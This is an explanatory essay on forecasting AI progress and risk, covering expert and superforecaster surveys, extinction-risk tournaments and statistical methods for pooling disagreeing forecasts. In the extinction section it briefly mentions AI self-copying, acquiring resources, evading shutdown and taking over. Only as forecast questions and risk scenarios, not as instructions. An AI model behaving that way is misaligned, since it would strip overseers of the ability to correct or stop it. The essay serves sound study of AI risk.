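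This result is noisier than it looks because the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. Still, the experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on several earlier benchmarks.

People who follow AI for a living have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about 5 hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, managed about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already seemed much too conservative by early March, even though the true figure behind the 12-hour estimate could have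 been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

The earliest of the company leaders' forecasts is also about to fail, since AI has not reached human level at everything and only a few weeks of 2026 remain. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. The panel may have underestimated the speed of progress, and the leaders with the earliest dates may have overestimated it.

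### When every group makes the same error

The small differences between professions in LEAP might seem to show that the panel is reliable, since people with different training and interests reached similar answers. But groups can also agree because they share an error, and a comparison between groups cannot detect one. The model from the section on averaging needs one more term:

forecast = truth + common error + group error + individual error

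When an analyst subtracts one group's average from another's, the truth drops out, and so does the common error. When the analyst averages the groups, the common error stays at full size. If its variance is κ², then

error variance of the average = κ² + τ²/G + σ²/(Gn)

Suppose four groups of 85 people forecast the years until HLMI, with an individual error of 20 years and a group error of 2 years. The average of all four groups would typically be off by about 1.5 years without a common error, and by 10.1 years with a common error of 10 years. The forecasts and the gaps between the groups would look the same in both cases.

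An error shared by the groups also distorts the accuracy check. Suppose that economists had forecast 12% on the programming benchmark and company staff 16%, on either side of the panel's 14%.

| Actual score | Economists' error (points) | Company staff's error (points) | Error of the midpoint (points) | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2 too low | 2 too high | 0 | 4 |
| 33% | 21 too low | 17 too low | 19 too low | 4 |

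If the score had been 14%, the two groups would have been equally accurate. With a score of 33%, the economists' squared error is about 1.5 times the company staff's (441 against 289), although nothing about the two groups has changed. Over many questions where everyone underestimates progress, the group that leans toward fast progress will build a better record, whether or not it has better information. Company leaders lean furthest that way, so they would gain the most.

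One remedy is to remove the panel's shared error before comparing the groups. An analyst can estimate from other questions how far the whole panel tends to fall short, raise everyone's forecasts by that amount, and score them again. If company staff are still more accurate, they probably know something about which abilities will come first. Otherwise, their advantage came only from their tendency to predict faster progress. This method needs many resolved questions, and LEAP has few so far. It also assumes that the panel will keep underestimating progress by the same amount, but members may adjust their forecasts once they notice the error.

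METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, and the first three LEAP surveys were finished by early November 2025. Company staff who answered them had little acceleration to report, so their agreement with economists and academics then is weak evidence that the groups agree now. LEAP questions the same panel every month, so later surveys can show whether company staff raised their forecasts before the others did. If they did, and the others followed once the new models became public, that would be good evidence that the staff had information the others lacked. If all the groups raised their forecasts together with each public release, the staff's view of unreleased models would seem to have added little.

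## Superforecasters and AI risk specialists on extinction

The professions on the LEAP panel gave similar forecasts, most of them about the next few decades. Superforecasters and AI risk specialists disagree much more about whether AI will wipe out humanity this century. Researchers have tried a version of the exchange check on this disagreement twice, over four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023, and the gap remained both times.

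### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Both groups forecast how likely AI and other dangers were to cause human extinction by 2100, or a *catastrophe* that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

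| Caused by AI by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Expert ÷ superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Experts also thought extinction from nuclear weapons and from biological threats was more likely than superforecasters did. This could mean that people who study a danger tend to rate its risk as high. But the gap was much wider for AI, so this tendency can't be the whole explanation.

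Forecasters in the four-stage tournament worked alone at first and then in teams. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers designed the stages to reward both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A superforecaster who knew something the experts had missed therefore had an incentive to explain it.

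Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for such questions, a form of peer prediction that rewards people for predicting other forecasters' judgments. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting Persuasion Tournament*, the call for volunteers, mentions it as a method the tournament could test. Reciprocal scoring gives each side a reason to understand the other, but not to agree with it. For example, a superforecaster who thinks the experts are wrong about extinction should still predict that they will say 3%.

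Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some readers and participants blamed the tournament for this. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another saw team discussion decline over the months.

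### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a second attempt, designed partly to test these complaints. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the risk above 10%.

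The question was slightly broader than extinction. An *existential catastrophe* also included a collapse that kept the population below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Before the debate, the skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk. Most of them later attended sessions where they could question specialists from Open Philanthropy (the foundation that funded the project), DeepMind and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

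| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to about 20, but the debate probably caused little of that change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

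Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement that remained. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the other group's own. However, people can summarize an argument well without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, so the 20-point gap does not represent the difference between superforecasters and AI experts in general. The AI experts in the tournament had given extinction a median probability of 3%. The follow-up is better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do.

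### How much could the next few years settle?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 questions whose answers might change someone's mind, and nearly all of those answers would be known by 2030. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of the questions and longer ones on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out how likely each participant should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

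The question that stood out as likely to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. Two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael show how the calculation works.

| Situation | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap (points) |
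|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| METR does not find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding was 15% likely, and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into a 22% chance, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today's. On their own logarithmic measure, answering the question would reduce disagreement by 5.35%, which was among the best results in the study.

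The improvement is small because forecasters whose probabilities are consistent can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. If they did, they should have moved already. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. If Blake's 15% is right, it is 20.9 points. All of the expected narrowing therefore comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, but Blake expects Yael's to fall.

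Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that someone at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. A 5% reduction is thus a forecast of how evidence will move people, and it doesn't limit what the evidence will be. If METR did find these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, and the concerned group's would hardly change.

Several popular topics had little effect on the forecasts. The median person in each group wouldn't change their forecast at all if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before release.

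Each group did care about its own side's opinion. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said that their own estimates had halved. The median skeptic wouldn't change their estimate in response, so the question would be expected to widen the gap. The skeptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5% or more by 2030. The two groups didn't treat each other as peers, as Elga would expect on such a controversial question.

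### Disagreement about when, and about the default

The groups were much closer on what AI will be able to do and on whether it will eventually go badly. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Both groups also estimated the chance of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The figures below are medians, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

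| When a severe outcome happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Much of the dispute is about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected that important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that companies and governments would adopt new systems slowly or keep some off the market.

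The two groups also started from different defaults, so timing doesn't explain all of their disagreement. Skeptics tended to think that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. These defaults can lead to very different estimates. If extinction requires five events in a row, each with a 25% chance once the ones before it have happened, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These invented examples give results close to the two groups' opening medians, and none of the probabilities in them is obviously unreasonable.

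Both kinds of chain are sensitive to how the steps depend on one another. If AI systems became able to defeat human defenses and had a reason to, the later steps toward extinction would be more likely than they look today. Raising each of the last four steps in the skeptics' chain from 25% to 60% increases the risk from 0.1% to 3%. The same kind of dependence can lower the risk in the concerned group's chain, because a society that has solved one safety problem is probably better placed to solve the next. Participants had little data to settle any of these numbers.

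### Two readings of the gap

Critics of the specialists can say that people enter the field because they already worry about AI. Selection certainly shaped the 2023 follow-up, because the organizers found the concerned group through Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community, where many people consider AI a leading threat. Some of the tournament's experts also studied threats to humanity for a living, and their field, like philosophy of religion, may have attracted people who already held the belief.

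But selection for worry can't easily explain the whole gap. AI conference authors surveyed in 2023, a much wider group, gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or a similar outcome. That question covered a broader outcome than the tournament's and had no deadline, but their estimates still seem closer to those of the tournament's AI experts than to those of its superforecasters.

Critics can argue that superforecasters rely too heavily on *base rates*, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and know too little about AI. Superforecasters' reputation rests mainly on predicting world events over two years or less. In one large comparison with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. Several skeptics acknowledged the limits of their expertise, and one wrote that a question on computing costs was far outside theirs.

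The follow-up weakens the charge that the skeptics were ignorant, since they put in far more hours than their opponents and still ended at 0.12%. But 80 hours of reading about a technology doesn't replace working on it, and technical knowledge may have mattered in ways that a summary of arguments doesn't show. The two sides also disagreed about which base rates apply. Skeptics pointed to failed predictions of technological disaster, such as the Y2K bug, while concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents.

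### Accuracy on AI and everything else

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) covers the 38 short-run tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
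|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so they are far from independent. Counted as roughly one result, they favor the experts by a factor of about 2.5. This is real but limited evidence that the experts had a better grasp of AI's pace. The experts were badly surprised too, with a median date of 2030 for the Olympiad gold, against 2035 for the superforecasters.

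The advantage disappeared over the full set of 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend.

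This gives some support to the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change, but less than it appears to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A "no change" rule scores well on such questions until an unlikely event does happen, and extinction would be such an event. The trend rule does not imply little change in AI, where the current trend is rapid change.

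Participants' short-run accuracy was unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Humanity's survival from 2022 to late 2026 is also weak evidence about which view is right, because both views made it almost certain. If the risk is the same every year, a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 implies a 99.84% chance of surviving the first four years, and a 0.38% chance implies 99.98%.

Questions that resolve in 2030 will better test who understands AI's long-term course. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across the board. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

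### Forecasters who expect HLMI soon

People who are very worried about AI can also be good at forecasting it, at least a year ahead. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed how well 421 people had forecast AI in 2025 in a survey. The AI Digest, a website on AI progress, had recruited them mostly through its newsletter and X. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

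| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
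| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Their benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which it did. They also expected the public to become much more worried than it did, a mistake one would expect from people who spend their time among others who share their concern.

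This record is hard to compare with the tournament's, so it doesn't show that worried forecasters understand AI better. The survey's respondents forecast one year ahead and could see recent trends, while the tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead, starting before ChatGPT existed. The survey had no separate group of superforecasters. Within it, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, with the later group ahead by a margin too small to be meaningful. The results are evidence that worried people are not poor forecasters, but they don't show that those people's timelines are right.

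### The gap in 2026

Superforecasters in LEAP no longer look like the cautious group. In the April and May results reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

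Three years is a small difference given that the experts put the middle half of their probability between 2039 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an earlier date on a narrower question, when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. They said 2028 and the experts said 2030.

In a later survey, which closed in June, panelists estimated the chance of a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance by 2050 and the median expert 62%. Members of the public said 35%.

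The institute can follow the same people over time, so we know that some of the narrowing comes from people changing their views. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap, from 0.36 to 0.17. We would expect this if superforecasters had given too little weight to AI's progress and then corrected themselves as results came in. They had been further off than the experts on the tournament's AI questions, so they had more to correct.

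The experts differ too; LEAP's include economists and policy specialists, while the tournament's AI figures came from people closer to AI risk. Comparing their answers on catastrophe, which both projects defined in the same way, shows how much this could matter. The tournament's median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's median expert gave it 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, LEAP's experts would be slightly less worried than the specialists were in 2022. Their estimate for slow progress is about the same as the superforecasters' was then.

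Specialists may have become less worried since 2022, as some of the concerned participants did in 2023, which would narrow the gap even if the panel had stayed the same. But LEAP's experts are a different group from the worried side of the 2022 dispute, so superforecasters could come to agree with them without moving far toward the specialists.

The harm question is a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. Forecasters mostly expected a major harm event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and someone can think such an event likely while thinking extinction almost impossible. The skeptics of 2023, for example, gave AI a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 but a 30% chance of some severe outcome within a thousand years. In LEAP, superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the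 next 20 years to be positive (69.8% to 57.5%), even though they gave a major harm event a higher chance than experts did.

Agreement on AGI dates is better evidence that something has changed, because slow timelines were one of the skeptics' main reasons for a low estimate. In the tournament, superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If superforecasters now expect AGI around 2047, their extinction estimates should have risen too, unless they have also become more confident that people can control AGI. Asking the 2022 participants the same extinction question again would show whether their estimates have risen, and would distinguish a change in their views from a difference between panels.

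## Pooling AI forecasts from groups that disagree

Governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety can't wait for superforecasters and AI risk specialists to agree. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Each of the several ways to combine these figures relies on an assumption about why the groups differ.

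### Mean, geometric mean of odds and median

The mean, or *linear pool*, adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

Averaging 3% and 0.38% gives 1.7%. This suits someone who thinks only one group has the right figure and that each group is equally likely to be the one.

The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p). It then multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

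pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The experts' 3% is odds of 0.0309, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, or a probability of about 1.1%. This method suits someone who thinks the experts overestimated the odds by the same factor by which the superforecasters underestimated them.

The two methods nearly agree when the groups are close, but they can differ greatly when the groups are far apart.

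| Question | Group medians | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, by region of training (2023 survey) | 10% and 5% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 12% and 2.13% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| AI extinction by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 3% and 0.38% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (after the 2023 debate) | 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

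In the last row, the mean is almost six times the geometric mean. The mean of two forecasts is always at least half the higher one, so the skeptics couldn't have brought it under 10% however confident they were. The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low forecasts. If the superforecasters in the tournament had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.1% to 0.1%, while the mean would have fallen only from 1.7% to 1.5%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other answers are, and such answers are common. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 0% chance that machines could do every occupation within ten years.

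The methods also respond differently to news. If both sides of the 2023 debate learned something that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten, the concerned group's forecast would rise from 20% to 71% and the skeptics' from 0.12% to 1.2%, for a new mean of 36%. Averaging the old forecasts first, which gives 10.1%, and then applying the news would give 53%. The geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order, which is convenient for anyone who updates a pooled forecast between surveys.

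*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) connects the choice between the mean and the geometric mean to how errors are scored. The mean goes with the Brier score, which treats 1% and 0.1% as nearly the same forecast, while the geometric mean goes with a logarithmic score, which treats them as very different. A planner who would act differently at 1% and at 0.1% therefore has a reason to prefer the geometric mean.

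Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it is unstable when a survey contains two separate blocs. If 85 superforecasters all said 0.38% and 84 experts all said 3%, the median would be 0.38%. Two more experts would raise it to 3%. Real forecasts are more scattered, so the jump would be smaller. Medians of related questions can also be inconsistent. The five long-run outcomes in the 2016 survey had median probabilities of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80% instead of 100%.

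### Pooling dates

Dates need more care, because a few people give very late ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, begun in 2012, that asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Their definition of HLMI was less demanding, since machines only had to do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

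*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that extreme errors are so common in single-figure forecasts generally that averages may never stabilize, and adding experts can make the averages worse. Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and pooling the distributions. Grace and colleagues did this by averaging respondents' curves, which is a linear pool applied to every future year.

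### Counting people or counting groups

A survey's average normally weights each person equally, so the largest group has the most influence. The alternatives are to weight each group equally or by its share of the whole field.

The 2016 forecasts show how much this matters. The forecast for HLMI was 28 years among the 36 respondents who had studied in China and 76 years among the 53 who had studied in the United States. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) reports that 57% of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference had first degrees from China and 13% from the United States. NeurIPS is one of the two conferences from which the 2016 survey drew its respondents. The table assumes that each country's curve has a constant yearly chance of HLMI, which is only roughly true.

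| Weights | China | United States | Years to a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per respondent | 40% | 60% | 49 (2065) |
| Equal weight per country | 50% | 50% | 44 (2060) |
| Share of NeurIPS authors in 2025 | 81% | 19% | 33 (2049) |

The last row describes what the field would say if its current members held the views of 2016 respondents with similar degrees. That is useful for reporting the field's opinion, but it isn't necessarily a better estimate of when HLMI will arrive. In the variance model described earlier, with variance τ² for group errors and σ² for individual ones, the best weights for groups with unrelated errors are

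weight on a group ∝ 1/(τ² + σ²/n)

where n is the number of respondents from the group. The group's share of the field doesn't appear. If there are no group errors, the weights are proportional to n, and each person gets one vote. If group errors are large, the weights are almost equal. They needn't be very large. With an individual error of 40 years and a group error of only 10, the best weights are 53% for the United States and 47% for China.

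When groups get equal weights, the pooled date depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Using the same kind of curve, equal weights for Asia (30 years) and North America (74 years) give a pooled date 46 years away. If the analyst splits Asia into two groups that both say 30 years, Asia gets two thirds of the weight and the pooled date drops to 39 years away. Two groups should count separately only if their errors are largely unrelated, and splitting one group in two doesn't make the errors unrelated.

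### How much a few groups can tell us

The weights above require an estimate of the group error, and a survey usually has only three or four groups to estimate it from. The table shows how imprecise that estimate is when the groups' average forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 years and the groups are large enough for individual noise to be negligible.

| Number of groups | True group error could be (years, 95% range) | Multiplier for a 95% range |
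|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 to 319 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 5.2 to 63 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5.7 to 37 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.9 to 18 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 7.6 to 15 | 2.1 |

Müller and Bostrom's survey had four groups: people from two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the most cited AI authors. Their median dates were 2048, 2040, 2050 and 2050, with a standard deviation of about 5 years. This is consistent with a group error of about 3 to 18 years. Some of that spread may be noise, because each group had only a few dozen members.

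The multiplier in the last column shows how far to widen the range around the pooled forecast:

range = pooled forecast ± multiplier × (standard deviation between groups)/√G

where G is the number of groups. In the 2016 survey, the regional forecasts were 30 years for Asia, 74 for North America and about 50 for Europe, taking the European figure from the regression. Because the regions differ by ratios, it makes sense to do the calculation with logarithms, and the pooled date is then 48 years away. An analyst who treated all the respondents from these regions as independent would report a 95% range of about 41 to 57 years. Treating the three regions as three observations gives 16 to 148 years.

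That range is too wide to plan with. Most of its width comes from not knowing the size of the group error. If other questions had shown that regional forecasts are typically off by a factor of about 1.6, the range would narrow to between 29 and 80 years. Both ranges assume that the regions' errors are unrelated and average out to zero. If all the regions share an error, the true range is wider.

Surveying more people would not help much. The interval around the pooled curve was narrower in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues warn that this is because the sample was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

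### Weighting by past performance

When some questions have known answers, an analyst can give more weight to people who did well on them. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes the best-known method, Cooke's *classical model*, in detail.

The analyst asks each expert about roughly ten quantities from the field whose true values are available, called calibration questions, alongside the questions that really matter. For each quantity, the expert gives five values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into six intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the intervals should contain about 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the true values. The analyst measures the mismatch as

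mismatch = 2N × (sum over the six intervals of s × ln(s/p))

where N is the number of questions, p is the share an interval should contain, and s is the share it did contain. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that someone with correct probabilities would show at least this much mismatch by chance.

Suppose the ten questions are about scores on AI benchmarks. One expert's intervals, from lowest to highest, contain 0, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 0 of the true scores. The mismatch is 2.2 and the accuracy 0.82. Another expert consistently underestimates progress, so the intervals contain 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The mismatch is 16.3 and the accuracy 0.006.

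Experts could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide intervals, so the model also measures *information*, which is how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with an even spread over the plausible range. Halving the distance between an expert's 5% and 95% values roughly doubles this score. An expert's weight is accuracy times information, or zero if accuracy is below a cutoff. The pooled forecast is the weighted mean of the experts' distributions.

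Information scores usually vary by less than a factor of three within a panel, while accuracy varies by several powers of ten, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy. If the two benchmark forecasters are equally informative, the first gets more than 99% of the weight. An analyst who chooses the cutoff that maximizes the pooled forecast's score typically uses only one or two experts.

Across 58 studies with 615 experts, performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 53 studies and on accuracy alone in 45. This comparison favors performance weights because Cooke scored them on the same questions used to set them. But they also beat equal weights when researchers set them with some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest.

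However, weighting can only change how much each of a panel's forecasts counts. In one study with five experts, statistical accuracy was below 0.0001 with either kind of weight.

One difficulty in applying this to AI surveys is that respondents answer too few questions. The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, but each researcher saw only four, and Cooke notes that even ten questions reveal only large differences between experts. An analyst could score whole regions rather than individual researchers. Each milestone had between 24 and 52 respondents, of whom perhaps 7 to 16 had trained in Asia.

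More seriously, accuracy on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. Cooke acknowledges that the outcomes of real interest are seldom known in time, so the evidence for the method comes from calibration questions, even for a panel on economic growth up to 2300. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasts of long-run risk, so the weights depend heavily on which short-run questions the analyst considers relevant.

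This is easy to see with a simpler performance weight, proportional to the probability each group had given to what happened. The table applies this weight to the tournament's extinction forecasts, treating the domain experts and the AI experts as one group.

| Record used to set the weights | Weight on experts | Pooled chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 short-run questions, on which the groups did about equally well | 50% | 1.7% |
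| Four results on AI progress, counted as one | 72% | 2.3% |
| Four results on AI progress, counted as independent | 98% | 3.0% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable, because the four results had a common cause. But it still assumes that someone who foresaw higher test scores is also a better judge of whether AI will kill everyone.

### Asking forecasters about one another

Peer prediction needs no past results. The analyst surveys people for their own answer and for their estimate of what others will answer, then looks for a mismatch between the two.

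For questions with a few possible answers, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than respondents predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is therefore higher than its actual share of the votes, so the rule rejects it even if most people chose it.

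McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, give figures that we can apply to an AI survey. Suppose the survey asks whether HLMI will arrive by 2060. Evidence for "no" will reach 80% of researchers if "no" is right and 70% if "yes" is right. The others will see evidence for "yes". Everyone starts out thinking both answers equally likely, knows these percentages, and votes for the answer their evidence favors.

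If the true answer is "yes", 70% of the researchers vote "no" and the majority is wrong. The "no" voters predict on average that 75.3% will vote "no", and the "yes" voters predict 74%, so the average prediction is about 75%. "Yes" receives 30% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule correctly selects it. If the true answer is "no", 80% vote "no", more than the predicted 75%, so the rule is right again.

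For numerical forecasts, Palley and Soll introduced *pivoting* in 2019. The problem it addresses is that a mean counts public evidence once for every forecaster, which leaves too little influence for what only some of them know. As *Neutral Pivoting* explains, the solution is to move the mean away from what people predicted others would say. If F is the mean forecast and P the mean peer prediction, then

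minimal pivot = 2F − P

neutral pivot = 3F − 2P

Suppose public evidence suggests that HLMI is 60 years away, but the right answer is 30. Half of the forecasters also have private evidence, which differs from person to person but points to 30 years on average, and they give it 80% of the weight. They forecast 36 years on average and the others forecast 60, so the mean forecast, F, is 48. The informed forecasters know that many people lack private evidence, and they expect the mean forecast to be 50.4 years. The others expect it to be 60, so the mean prediction, P, is 55.2. The minimal pivot is then 40.8 years. The neutral pivot is 33.6 years, which is much closer to 30 than the mean forecast is.

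The neutral pivot is the largest correction of this type whose expected squared error, in a large crowd, never exceeds that of the mean, whatever the share of informed forecasters and the strength of their evidence. Rilling, the paper's author, tested it in 12 experiments, on questions such as the calories in a pictured meal, and it beat the mean in all of them. In experiments with biased coins, it reduced the typical error by 27% to 30% when the informed participants had each seen different tosses, but by only 8% when they had all seen the same extra tosses. Members of a group that shares one source of insight are more like the participants who had all seen the same tosses. Gains from other methods of this type are also modest. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that five peer-prediction algorithms slightly improved accuracy on many datasets.

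None of these methods can remove a bias that everyone shares. If all the forecasts and all the peer predictions are 20 years too late, the neutral pivot is also too late by 3 × 20 − 2 × 20 = 20 years.

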